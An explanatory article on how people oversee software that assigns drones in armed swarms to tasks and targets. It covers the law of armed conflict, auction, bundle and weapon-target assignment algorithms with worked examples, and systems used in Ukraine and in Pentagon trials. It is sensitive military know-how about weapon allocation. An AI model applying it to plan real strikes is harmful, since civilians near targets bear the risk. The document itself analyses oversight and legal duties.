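# Human oversight of automated task and target allocation in drone swarms

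## What does a human oversee when software assigns drones to tasks?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and that people command as a unit. Swarms can search a large area quickly and carry on after losing a member, so armed forces and rescue services are interested in them. One person cannot steer a dozen aircraft by hand, so software works out which drone should do what, and a human supervisor approves the software's choice, changes it or watches the drones carry it out.

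Experts disagree on how many drones make a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, requires only that the robots coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Some experts it cites accept two machines, while others want at least forty. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a German Aerospace Center paper, sets the minimum at three under a single command authority. Coordination matters more than the number of drones. Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, but each reportedly had its own pilot, according to *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. People coordinated that attack, so it did not need software to divide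 the work among the drones.

A task is a piece of work that one drone can do, such as searching a valley, following a truck or returning to refuel. An allocation is the decision about which drone takes which task or target, and the planner is the software that computes it, either at a ground station or spread across the drones. A plan is an allocation together with its order and timing. The planner compares plans using an objective function, a formula that scores each plan and puts a weight on each goal. If the formula awards 10 points for every target a drone reaches and subtracts 1 point for every minute of flight, the planner will tend to assign the nearest drone, whether its route crosses open water or a school, because the formula counts only targets reached and flight time.

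### Four decisions in one attack

A swarm attack involves four decisions, which discussions of "human control" often treat as one. Someone names an object as a target. Someone with authority decides that the force may attack it. A person or a program chooses which drone will attack, which is called allocation, and a person or a program releases the weapon.

The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them", which combines choosing targets with choosing what to use against them. The manual's procedure separates these decisions. After the commander sets objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, and a designated authority validates them. Staff then analyse which capabilities could produce the desired effect. The commander decides and assigns forces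 only after this analysis, and units then plan and carry out the mission and assess the result. In the manual, a "target" is something the enemy uses and the force is considering for possible engagement, so calling something a target does not give permission to shoot at it. Planning runs days or weeks ahead for targets that staff know about in advance, and hours ahead for those that appear during the fighting.

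A swarm can go through the same decisions in minutes. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a simulated mission in which one operator supervised two unarmed aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

The mission starts with a search. When a vehicle's sensor passes over something, the software alerts the operator, who names it as a target by labelling it hostile, unknown or friendly and giving it a priority. The software adds a task to follow the object and, if it is hostile, another to destroy it. A simulated command centre separately sends permission to fire in a text message. Meanwhile, the planner matches vehicles to tasks and puts each vehicle's tasks in order. Once the armed drone reaches the hostile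 target, it follows the target until the operator approves the missile launch.

So people made three of the four decisions, and software made the other. Cummings and colleagues chose this division deliberately. Their operator approves which tasks go into the plan but does not have to choose which vehicle performs each one, because making that choice for every vehicle would take attention better spent on other work.

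This experiment had only one armed drone, so the planner did not have to choose which drone would attack. It determined when that drone would arrive and which other tasks would wait. If there were a second armed drone, with a heavier missile, on the far side of a town, the operator's label and the command centre's permission would be the same, but the attack could be very different depending on which drone the planner sent.

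Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement that leaves more to the machines. A human picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to engage it, and the swarm then selects the attacking unit by criteria such as proximity and payload. This authorisation is an engagement approval, meaning permission to use force against a target or a defined set of targets. Unless the designers add a further step, it also covers weapon release by a drone the human did not choose.

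### Where a person can step in

A person can influence an allocation at five points, from before the mission to after it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich classify most of these points with two terms, using a scheme from Baum and Laux. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without a human decision, and "on the loop" if it can proceed alone while the human supervises and may change what it does.

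People can first exercise oversight by setting the swarm's goals and limits. They choose the weights in the objective function, draw boundaries on the map and fix the hours of operation. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to get used to the idea that "you need a box". The box limits where and when the swarm operates, but doesn't determine which drone does which task.

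In an in-the-loop arrangement, a human approves each plan. In the simulated mission of Cummings and colleagues, a button lights up when the planner has a better plan, and the vehicles receive no new tasks until the operator accepts it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took a similar approach in its CODE programme, where unmanned vehicles recommended actions to a supervisor. The supervisor could approve or reject these, or send the group to collect more data.

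An operator who dislikes a plan may be able to edit it. In a system built by Cummings and colleagues, the operator can drag an unassigned task into a triangle on the screen. The planner then tries to fit the task in and displays the resulting schedule beside the current one and its own proposal. If the task breaks a time or fuel limit, or is displaced by a higher-priority task, it pops back out of the triangle. The operator can test changes to the task list fairly quickly this way, but does not use it to assign a particular task to a particular drone.

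In the next form of oversight, a human watches the swarm, which acts unless the human stops it. This works only if the human notices a problem in time and still has a working link to the swarm. With guided weapons, the human can still intervene after launch. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, describes crews steering a munition away from its intended point of impact after civilians or friendly troops unexpectedly appear there.

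Review after a mission can only affect later missions, and its value depends on what was recorded. The Lieber Institute commentary on swarms lists what a good log could contain, including when the sensors disagreed, the probability the system assigned to its determination, and the time of each step. If an adversary has spent weeks gradually distorting the data the swarm receives about its surroundings, such a log won't reveal it, because the entries will be wrong but consistent with one another.

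Of these opportunities, only approval and editing can show a person a specific allocation before it takes effect. The person who sets the limits shapes allocations without seeing any of them, while someone watching the swarm sees an allocation that the drones are already carrying out.

### Central planning and planning spread across the drones

A supervisor's view of the swarm depends partly on where the planning happens. In central planning, one computer gathers information from the whole swarm, computes a single plan and sends each drone its part. In distributed planning, each drone works from its own information and exchanges messages with the others until they agree. In some designs, these messages are bids for tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a mixed design in which "squad leaders" receive commands from above and pass instructions to the drones around them.

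A central plan exists in one place before any drone acts on it, so the system can display it and hold it for approval. An investigator can later rerun the planner on the same inputs to see how it produced the plan. However, an attack on the central computer can cripple the swarm unless another unit is ready to take over.

Distributed planning is faster and more resilient, but it gives the human less of that visibility. Cummings and colleagues chose it so that vehicles could swap tasks among themselves faster than a ground station or a human could respond, and keep going when the radio link to the ground failed. Those are good engineering reasons, but the human is least likely to know which vehicle is doing which task during these fast swaps and link failures.

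Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude from this that a human in the loop is "virtually impossible" under distributed control. They rate central control "high" for human integration and distributed and mixed designs "low", based on a qualitative reading of other studies and no new measurements. Their conclusion about distributed control is too strong, because the simulated mission had a human in the loop even though the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves. The ground station used its own central copy of the planner to check whether a set of tasks was feasible, then waited for the operator's consent before passing the tasks on.

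The operator, though, consented only to the set of tasks. The comparison screen showed how much area the vehicles would search under each plan and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would take on. Once the tasks had been sent out, the vehicles could trade them. The operator was therefore in the loop for approving the tasks but not for allocating them, which suggests that asking whether a system "has a human in the loop" is too coarse a question. It matters which decision requires a person's approval. Designers settle that before the swarm flies, and the Lieber Institute commentary warns that a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required".

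### Why it matters which drone goes

One could argue that commanders have always delegated such decisions, so assigning drones to tasks may be a routine matter once a human has approved every target. A general who orders an attack does not pick the aircraft, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote Indian doctrine that calls for "centralised intent and decentralized execution".

The law of armed conflict covers the choice of which drone attacks a target, as well as the choice of target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A human who only approves the target addresses the first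 duty but not the second. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that it is much too restrictive to read the duty about means and methods as requiring only accurate bombing in populated areas. When a general delegates the choice of aircraft, the subordinate who makes it takes on these duties. Planning software cannot take them on, so a human must have considered the choice, either case by case or when setting the rules the software follows.

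Two attacks on the same target can differ greatly in their physical effects. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in an Urban Environment* (2024) compares a 2,000-pound American bomb that contains about 550 pounds of explosive with a 250-pound guided bomb that contains 50. The smaller weapon does not always do less harm, because a heavy bomb with a delayed fuze can bury itself before it explodes, which may spare neighbouring buildings. A fuze that detonates the bomb in the air reduces damage to structures and protects people sheltering inside them, but it scatters more fragments among people in the open. The direction of approach and the exact aimpoint also change who is at risk. American staff therefore estimate the likely civilian harm for a particular method of attack on a particular target. If the drones in a swarm carry different warheads, or start from different sides of a town, the choice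 of drone largely determines the method of attack.

Task allocation also determines when a drone arrives. A street that was empty when a commander approved the attack may have people in it twenty minutes later. Quéguiner notes that when time passes between decision and attack, the attacker must update the information. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack.

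Finally, an allocation determines which targets the swarm leaves alone when there are more targets than drones. Article 57 covers one version of this choice. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the same duty among the rules of customary law, which can bind states that never joined the treaty. If two radar sites have equal military value, but one is on a hill and the other is beside a block of flats, a planner that scores only target value and flying time will pick whichever is closer. Cummings and colleagues make the general point that such algorithms can account only for quantities that someone identified as important at the design stage. The moral problem also arises outside war, for example in a flood rescue, where the plan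 determines who waits longest on a roof.

Not every allocation matters much. Swapping two identical drones that are flying side by side changes little beyond fuel use. The law also doesn't always require the least harmful plan. An attacker need not pick a weapon that makes the mission less likely to succeed, and the test for excessive civilian harm is based on the information reasonably available at the time. But someone must still be able to compare the alternatives, and planning software can produce a new plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. Human oversight therefore depends on whether a person can tell if such a plan is good, and whether people who have the power to change it do so.

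## How does software decide which drone takes which task or target?

In the simplest kind of allocation, every drone gets one task and every task gets one drone. Mathematicians call the search for the best such plan the assignment problem. The planner starts from a table of what each task is worth if a particular drone does it. Suppose three drones have to cover three tasks, and the objective function produces these values:

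| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Drone B | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Drone C | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers could reflect how far each drone has to fly and how good its camera is. The planner has to find the plan with the largest total.

An obvious approach is to take the highest value in the table first, which assigns A to task 1 for 10 points. The highest remaining value is B's 5 on task 2, which leaves C with task 3 for 3 points. The total is 18. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it takes the best available pairing at each step and never revises earlier ones.

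The best plan, which scores 20, sends A to task 2, B to task 1 and C to task 3. A loses two points by giving up task 1, but B gains four by moving there from task 2. Someone who looks only at A will see the drone with the best score on task 1 flying to task 2, and may well think this is a mistake.

Three drones and three tasks allow only six plans, so a person can list them all. Ten of each allow 3,628,800 plans, and twenty of each allow more than two billion billion. The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best plan without listing every one. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of drones, so planning for a swarm twice as large takes about eight times as long.

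The Hungarian method needs the whole table, which is a drawback for a swarm. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a German Aerospace Center paper on missile defence, describes two ways to provide it. The swarm can use central planning, or every aircraft can hold an identical copy of the data and solve the same problem for itself.

### An auction with prices

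An auction algorithm can find the same plan through a series of bids. Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* describes a version he first proposed in 1979. The algorithm keeps a number for each task, called its price, which can start at zero. A drone without a task subtracts each task's price from the task's value to that drone, then bids for the task with the largest difference. The bid raises that task's price by the gap between the drone's best and second-best differences, plus a small fixed amount called epsilon. The drone takes the task, and any drone that held it has to bid again. The auction ends when every drone has a task.

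With epsilon at 0.25, the three-drone example takes four bids:

1. A compares 10, 8 and 3 and bids for task 1. Its best option beats its second best by 2, so the price of task 1 rises to 2.25.
2. For B, task 1 is now worth 9 − 2.25 = 6.75, which is still better than 5 for task 2. B takes task 1 from A, and the price rises by another 2 points to 4.25.
3. For A, task 1 is now worth only 5.75, while task 2 is worth 8. A takes task 2, and its price rises to 2.50.
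4. For C, task 1 is worth 1.75 and task 2 is worth 1.50. Task 3 still has a price of zero and is worth 3, so C takes it.

The result is the best plan, with a total of 20. The greedy method missed it because it used only A's score on task 1. In the auction, a drone's bid depends on how much it would lose by taking its next-best task instead. B would lose more than A by giving up task 1, so B gets it.

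The size of epsilon can affect whether the auction ends and how good the plan is. If epsilon is zero, several drones competing for a smaller number of equally attractive tasks can take them from one another forever without raising the price. A large epsilon makes the auction finish sooner but can lead to a worse plan. With an epsilon of 3, A's opening bid raises the price of task 1 to 5, which makes task 2 the best option for B. The auction then stops after three bids at the greedy plan, with a total of 18.

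Bertsekas proves that the final total is within n times epsilon of the best possible total, where n is the number of drones. If all the values are whole numbers, every total is too, so a plan that falls less than one point short of the best must be the best. An epsilon below 1/n, or below one third for three drones, therefore guarantees the best plan.

A small epsilon can make the auction slow, because the number of bids tends to grow in proportion to the largest value divided by epsilon. Programmers often get round this by running the auction several times with a smaller epsilon each time, and starting each run from the previous run's final prices. (Those prices can also help to prove that a plan is the best one.)

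The bidding can be spread across several computers and needs no fixed order. Bertsekas describes versions in which bidders act at unpredictable times, using prices that may be out of date because messages arrive late, and cites a proof that these versions also work. This makes auctions attractive for drones that communicate by radio.

### Drones that bid for several tasks

A drone on a real mission often has several tasks to do in order. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm for this problem. Many later studies use it as a point of comparison, and Cummings and colleagues used it to divide the work in their simulated search mission.

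A bundle is one drone's list of tasks. The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone calculates how much each task would add to the score of its current list. That gain is the drone's bid for the task. Among the tasks where its bid beats the highest one it has on record, the drone adds the task with the largest gain. It repeats this until its list is full or it can't add any task that would raise the score.

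In the second phase, each drone sends its bids to its neighbours, which pass them on. Every drone records the highest bid it knows of for each task and which drone made it. When a drone learns that another has bid more for a task on its list, it gives the task up. The drones then fill the gaps in their lists and exchange bids again, until the lists stop changing.

A drone that loses one task may have to give up others. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark study, describes a rule under which the drone also releases every task it added after the lost one, because its bids for those tasks assumed it would do the lost one too. For example, a drone might have one task 4 km away and another 6 km away along the same straight road. Each task adds 10 points to its score, and each kilometre of flight subtracts 1. The nearer task is worth 6 points,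 and the drone bids 8 for the farther one because it takes only another 2 km. If a second drone wins the nearer task, the bid of 8 is out of date, because the farther task is worth only 4 on its own. A supervisor may therefore see several assignments change at once after a single higher bid.

The drones exchange very little information. Cummings and colleagues explain that a drone needs the values that the others assign to a task, but not their positions or planned routes. This reduces radio traffic, but it also means that no single drone has all the information behind the plan.

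If each drone may take only one task, the algorithm reaches a total of 18 in the three-drone example. All three drones bid for task 1, and A wins with 10 against 9 and 6. B then wins task 2 with 5 against C's 4, which leaves C with task 3. Each drone bids the full value of a task, so the bids don't reflect that B has worse alternatives than A.

Choi and colleagues prove that the drones will agree on a plan in which no two of them have the same task, and that its total value will be at least half of the best possible. When each drone takes one task, every pairing the algorithm chooses rules out at most two pairings from the best plan: the one that uses the same drone and the one that uses the same task. Neither can be worth more than the chosen pairing, or the algorithm would have chosen it instead, so the best plan can be worth at most twice as much as the algorithm's plan.

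The three-drone plan reaches 90% of the best total, well above this minimum, but some cases come close to it. If A scores 10 and 9 on two tasks, and B scores 9 and 0, A wins the first task with the highest bid and B is left with nothing useful to do. The total is 10, whereas giving A the second task and B the first would total 18.

The proof requires, among other conditions, that taking on a task never makes another task more valuable to the same drone. The road example breaks this condition because the farther task is worth 4 points alone and 8 after the nearer one. In such cases, the drones may keep trading tasks without settling. The guarantee of at least half the best total also requires accurate information. Drones with different information about the situation can still agree on who does what, but the plan may be poor.

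The guarantee also depends on messages getting through. Cummings and colleagues state it for a network in which every vehicle can reach every other, directly or through relays. If a ridge splits a swarm into two groups, each group can form its own consistent plan, and both may send a drone to the same target. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019) found that, even without a complete split, a version of the algorithm in which drones don't wait for one another departed from its theoretical behaviour in simulations of realistic wireless networks.

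Bidding for one task at a time also handles neighbouring tasks badly, because the first bid doesn't reflect how little extra travel the next task will then need. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested a method in which robots bid for whole clusters of nearby tasks. Its median result was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the optimum than the bundle algorithm's, and it stayed above roughly 90% of the optimum in every configuration. It also needed fewer rounds, since one bid could settle a whole cluster. The tests scored plans by total travel, so they favoured a method that keeps neighbouring tasks together.

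Bertsekas's auction is guaranteed to find the best plan if epsilon is small enough, but the bundle algorithm is not. Autenrieb and Ostermann's statement that auction methods in general give up this guarantee is therefore too broad. A supervisor who knows only that a swarm "uses an auction" knows little about how good its plans are.

### When two weapons can attack one target

Weapons miss, so it can make sense to send two drones to the same target. The problem of distributing weapons over targets so that the expected surviving value is smallest is called weapon-target assignment. Its formula is:

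minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it. Each factor in the product is the probability that one of the weapons assigned to target j fails to destroy it. The product is therefore the probability that the target survives them all, provided that one weapon's failure doesn't affect another's chance of failing. The sum is the expected total value of the targets that survive.

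Suppose two weapons each have a 0.6 probability of destroying either target, and the targets are worth 10 and 6. With one weapon on each target, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4. With both on the first target, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 6 = 7.6. The planner should therefore send one weapon to each.

If the second target is worth 3 instead of 6, one weapon on each leaves 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, while both on the first leaves 1.6 + 3 = 4.6. The better plan is now to send both weapons to the first target and none to the second. The switch happens at a value of 4, so an analyst's choice between 3.9 and 4.1 for the second target determines whether a weapon is sent to it.

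The hit probabilities also affect the plan. If the targets are worth 10 and 6 but jamming cuts each weapon's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, one weapon on each leaves 11.2 and both on the first leaves 10.9. The plan reverses again, even though nobody has changed the values assigned to the targets.

The benefit of sending a weapon to a target depends on which other weapons are going there, so the planner can't score each pairing separately and add up the scores, as it could in the three-drone example. The Hungarian method therefore does not solve this problem in general.

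### How hard the weapon problem is

If each of twenty weapons can go to any of twenty targets, there are about 10²⁶ possible plans. Computer scientists classify weapon-target assignment as NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed plan leaves less than, say, 50 points of target value intact, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a plan quickly. A fast method would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

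This classification describes the worst case, and many actual cases are much easier. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (2007) reports that no previous exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. An earlier version of the same work, *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2004), presented methods that found the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal plans for up to 200 of each within a few seconds.

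Software can now solve far larger problems. In *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) solved a problem with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets in 184 seconds on a desktop computer. They used a method by Bertsimas and Paskov that considers sets of weapons for each target. There are far too many possible sets to list, so the program starts with a few promising ones and finds the best plan using only those. This also gives each weapon a price, much as an auction does for tasks. The program uses the prices to look for sets that would improve the plan, and repeats the process until it finds none.

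The answer may still contain fractions, such as half a missile for each of two targets. The program removes these by rounding or by exploring alternatives. Because of the rounding, the final plan is not guaranteed to be the best, though it is typically very close.

The ratio of weapons to targets can affect computing time more than the size of the problem does. With 5,000 targets, the program took 22 seconds to assign 5,000 weapons and more than 19 minutes to assign 7,500. With 100 weapons and 100 targets, it took a few hundredths of a second, so a central computer should be able to quickly find a nearly optimal plan for a single attack by a swarm of that size.

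### Sharing the weapon problem among drones

Without a central computer, the drones themselves have to account for how their weapons interact. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the consensus auction for this purpose. In each round, every drone lists the changes it could make with its own weapons and calculates how much each would improve the plan. The drones exchange these lists, merge them and accept the change with the largest gain. They then delete every other change that involves the same weapon or the same target, because those gains no longer hold. They repeat these two steps with the remaining changes until the merged list is empty.

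In a simple example, two drones each have one weapon with a 0.6 chance of success, and two targets are worth 10 and 3. Either weapon would initially remove 6 points of expected value from the first target or 1.8 from the second. If the first drone takes the first target, the only change left on the list sends the second drone to the second target, and the drones accept that too. In the next round, the second drone calculates that switching to the first target would remove another 2.4 points there and give up 1.8 at the second. It switches, and the expected surviving value falls from 5.2 to 4.6, the lowest possible. The original consensus auction allows only one drone per target, so it would have stopped at 5.2.

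Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from changes with no weapon or target in common add up, so the drones can accept many such changes in one round. But the method stops once no single change helps, so it can miss a better plan that requires two drones to switch together, as A and B must to get from 18 to 20 in the three-drone example.

Mammadov and colleagues compared their plans with the optimum on small problems, which had two to five targets and one to three drones with up to three weapons each. After one or two rounds of communication, the median plan was nearly as good as the optimum. On larger problems, with up to 30 targets and 15 drones carrying up to ten weapons each, the method beat two other distributed methods. One of these was the original consensus auction, which is at an obvious disadvantage because of its one-drone limit. The researchers did not compare plans with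 the optimum at this scale, so the larger tests don't show how much better the plans could have been.

They count rounds of communication and report no running times, on the grounds that radio delays matter far more than computing time and that every transmission can give away a drone's position. However, each round requires the lists from all the drones, so one drone with a bad connection could hold up the rest.

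### Shooting in several stages

So far, the planner has made all its decisions at once, which is the static version of the problem. In the dynamic version, weapons fire over several time intervals, and the planner checks between intervals which targets have survived. Air defenders call this "shoot-look-shoot". If the first missile destroys its target, the second can be aimed at another target.

An exact solution to the dynamic version would specify what to fire in every possible situation. With 400 targets, each either destroyed or surviving, the number of possible situations has 121 digits. Even approximate versions of this approach have been slow. Pytlak and colleagues cite earlier work in which the computation took several hours for 60 weapons and 60 targets.

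One shortcut is receding-horizon control. The planner plans all the remaining intervals using simple assumptions about the future, but carries out only the plan for the current one. It then checks which targets have survived and plans again. In simulations with 400 weapons, 400 targets and three intervals, planning took between two and three seconds for the first interval and less than a second for each later interval.

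The dynamic method left an average surviving value of about 1,300, compared with about 2,460 for a static plan. About 40 targets survived in both cases, so the improvement came from destroying higher-value targets. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, the dynamic method gave no clear advantage, presumably because other valuable targets always remained, whether or not earlier shots had succeeded.

Much of the improvement must come from checking between shots which targets remain, since the static plan used all 400 weapons without checking. It is unclear how close the dynamic plans came to the best possible ones, because Pytlak and colleagues had no exact solution to compare them with. Their simulated defenders always knew which targets they had destroyed, and no new targets appeared after the start. Real attacks may differ on both points, and Pytlak and colleagues give the arrival of new targets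 as one reason for studying the dynamic problem.

Their planner also used up every weapon by the last interval if any target remained, because the formula assigns no cost to missiles and an extra shot can only reduce the surviving value. A commander who wants to keep ten interceptors for the next day would have to add that requirement to the problem. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a cost for each weapon, and the formula that Mammadov and colleagues use already has one.

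### Why practical planners approximate

Although a desktop computer can handle thousands of weapons, planners in the field don't always compute the best plan, partly because communication is limited and the formulas above leave out much of what happens in the air. Which target an interceptor should take depends on the path it can fly, and the best path depends on the target. Autenrieb and Ostermann explain that solving both problems together takes too long to be useful during an engagement, even for moderate numbers of interceptors.

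Practical systems assign targets and steer interceptors in separate steps. They score each pairing of interceptor and target independently of the others, choose an assignment, and keep it fixed until the next update while each interceptor steers towards its target. The scores ignore interactions between pairings, such as the risk that two interceptors will collide or any benefit from approaching a target from two sides. The Hungarian method can find the assignment with the best total score, but another assignment may work better in flight because of these interactions.

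Autenrieb and Ostermann give a typical scoring formula, which adds up the distance to the target, the relative speed, the threat level and the target's importance to the mission. Engineers have to choose a weight for each quantity. Autenrieb and Ostermann think such weights work only for the scenario the engineers had in mind.

They tried replacing the formula with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. At each update, their program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, the priorities of the defended sites and the previous assignment. They instructed it in writing to prefer short distances, protect high-priority sites and avoid frequent reassignment. The model returned a list of target numbers, one per interceptor, and the program checked that the list was valid. If the model repeatedly gave unusable answers or took too long, the program switched to a conventional algorithm.

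In one simulated scenario, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets that flew straight and didn't try to evade. The interceptors hit all ten. Each query to the model took one to two seconds, which would be fast enough for assignments that change only every few seconds. The conventional algorithms did about as well in the same scenario, so the model could do the job but showed no clear advantage over them.

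Even the tie is hard to interpret, because the simulation could start from a plan computed by the Hungarian method, and the model's instructions were to keep the previous plan unless a change was clearly better. A model that rarely changed a good plan would have done well. The result also comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence of what stronger ones could do.

The language model makes priorities easier to state, since a commander can write "protect high-priority assets" without choosing a number. But those priorities still conflict. With a numerical formula, anyone can calculate how many extra kilometres the planner will accept to stop a more dangerous target. The written instructions don't specify this trade-off, so a reviewer would have to test the model in many situations to find it.

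## What do operators of armed drone groups decide today?

In the armed drone groups that companies and armed forces flew in 2025 and 2026, the operator usually picked a target, or an area to search for one, and ordered the attack. Software then determined which drone attacked, when, and in what order. Published descriptions rarely mention whether the operator saw this allocation before it took effect. Much of the information comes from the companies that sell the software, so it warrants some caution.

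### Swarmer: a target zone and an order to attack

Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer since 2024. The Wall Street Journal described one attack in September 2025. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the passage in which three drones flew to a Russian position at night and "decided among themselves exactly when to strike".

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a crew of an operator, a mission planner and a navigator. The operator sets a zone in which a reconnaissance drone looks for enemy positions, orders strikes on targets marked in the drone's video, and can abort the mission. Two bombers attack, each with up to 25 small bombs. The software times each bomber's attack according to its distance from the target, remaining battery power and available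 bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

With only two bombers, the rule for stopping may matter more than which one goes first, because it determines how many of up to 50 bombs fall on the position. The operator can abort, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres in a minute, so an order to stop could easily arrive too late.

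Accounts of the Journal's report differ on when the human authorises the attack. According to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the operator starts the mission by sending the drones a search area and a command to attack the target when they detect it. One drone then finds the target and plots a route, and the others choose when to drop their bombs. In this version, the operator gives permission before anyone has seen the target on that flight, whereas in DeepLearning.AI's version a human looks at the video before authorising the attack. Both could be accurate if crews use the software in different ways, but they involve very different amounts of human judgement.

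The software can also change the plan during a mission, for example when a drone's battery runs low, as Cherevko reported in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software that helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Fink and Westlake, who say they develop such systems, present this as human control of "the critical decision". But the choice of drone can also affect the risk to people near the target, because drones may carry different payloads. None of these accounts describes the operator comparing the possible drones and approving one.

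### Auterion: five aim points and one button

Auterion, another drone software company, gives the operator more say over where each drone hits. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells in Ukrainian an August 2026 report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, who watched a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. Five small quadcopters took off towards a Cold War-era British tank. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture on a handheld screen and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed a single button.

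From then on the drones flew themselves. Each had locked onto its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew the last 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. At 20 metres per second, that distance takes ten seconds, which would give an operator little time to reconsider.

The operator chose five points on one tank and so decided how many drones would attack it and where they would hit. All that remained was to assign a drone to each point. If the drones carried the same load and started side by side, this assignment hardly mattered, and having the operator approve it on a screen would have added nothing.

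An earlier test left more to the software. In January 2026, three Auterion drones with live explosives attacked three inflatable tanks in Florida, as part of a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single operator designated the targets and left the details to the software (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026). The narrator of the Pentagon's video said instead that a fourth drone, the leader, "will identify what needs to be hit". The accounts differ on whether the operator or the lead drone chose the targets, but in both the software coordinated the attack. This was an easy case because the drones were similar and so were the tanks, so almost any plan that sent one drone to each tank would do.

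Allocation becomes harder when the drones differ. Auterion (2025) announced a demonstration in Munich that combined eight short-range attack drones with two medium-range fixed-wing aircraft from different manufacturers. In such a group, sending the wrong type of drone to a target could use up the only one able to reach a more distant target. The company described the group as "guided by human operators", which leaves unclear whether the operators chose the aircraft for each target or only the targets.

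Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing a strike, although the technology can already work without this check. A Pentagon official said that the drones in Swarm Forge can find and attack a target autonomously but that a human commander confirms the choice, and called this arrangement "on the loop". If the attack can't begin without that confirmation, the human is in the loop for choosing the target, under the definitions that Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich use. "On the loop" may still describe what happens after the commander confirms the target.

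In a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, some companies' drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, and the commanders rejected the targets. The official suspected that the software was relying on earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. The trial is good evidence that people can catch some targeting mistakes, but it didn't test whether they would notice if the software sent the wrong drone to a legitimate target.

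### Giving orders in plain language

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is developing software that would let one person command many kinds of unmanned vehicle at once. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November 2026. The programme had begun in January as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. Because the software is still in development, the programme is evidence of what the Pentagon wants operators to do, not of what they do in combat.

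The operator would speak or type an instruction, and the software would turn it into commands for the vehicles. In the January announcement from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said the instructions should express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The operator would therefore use words, instead of numerical weights, to specify much of what engineers usually put into an objective function.

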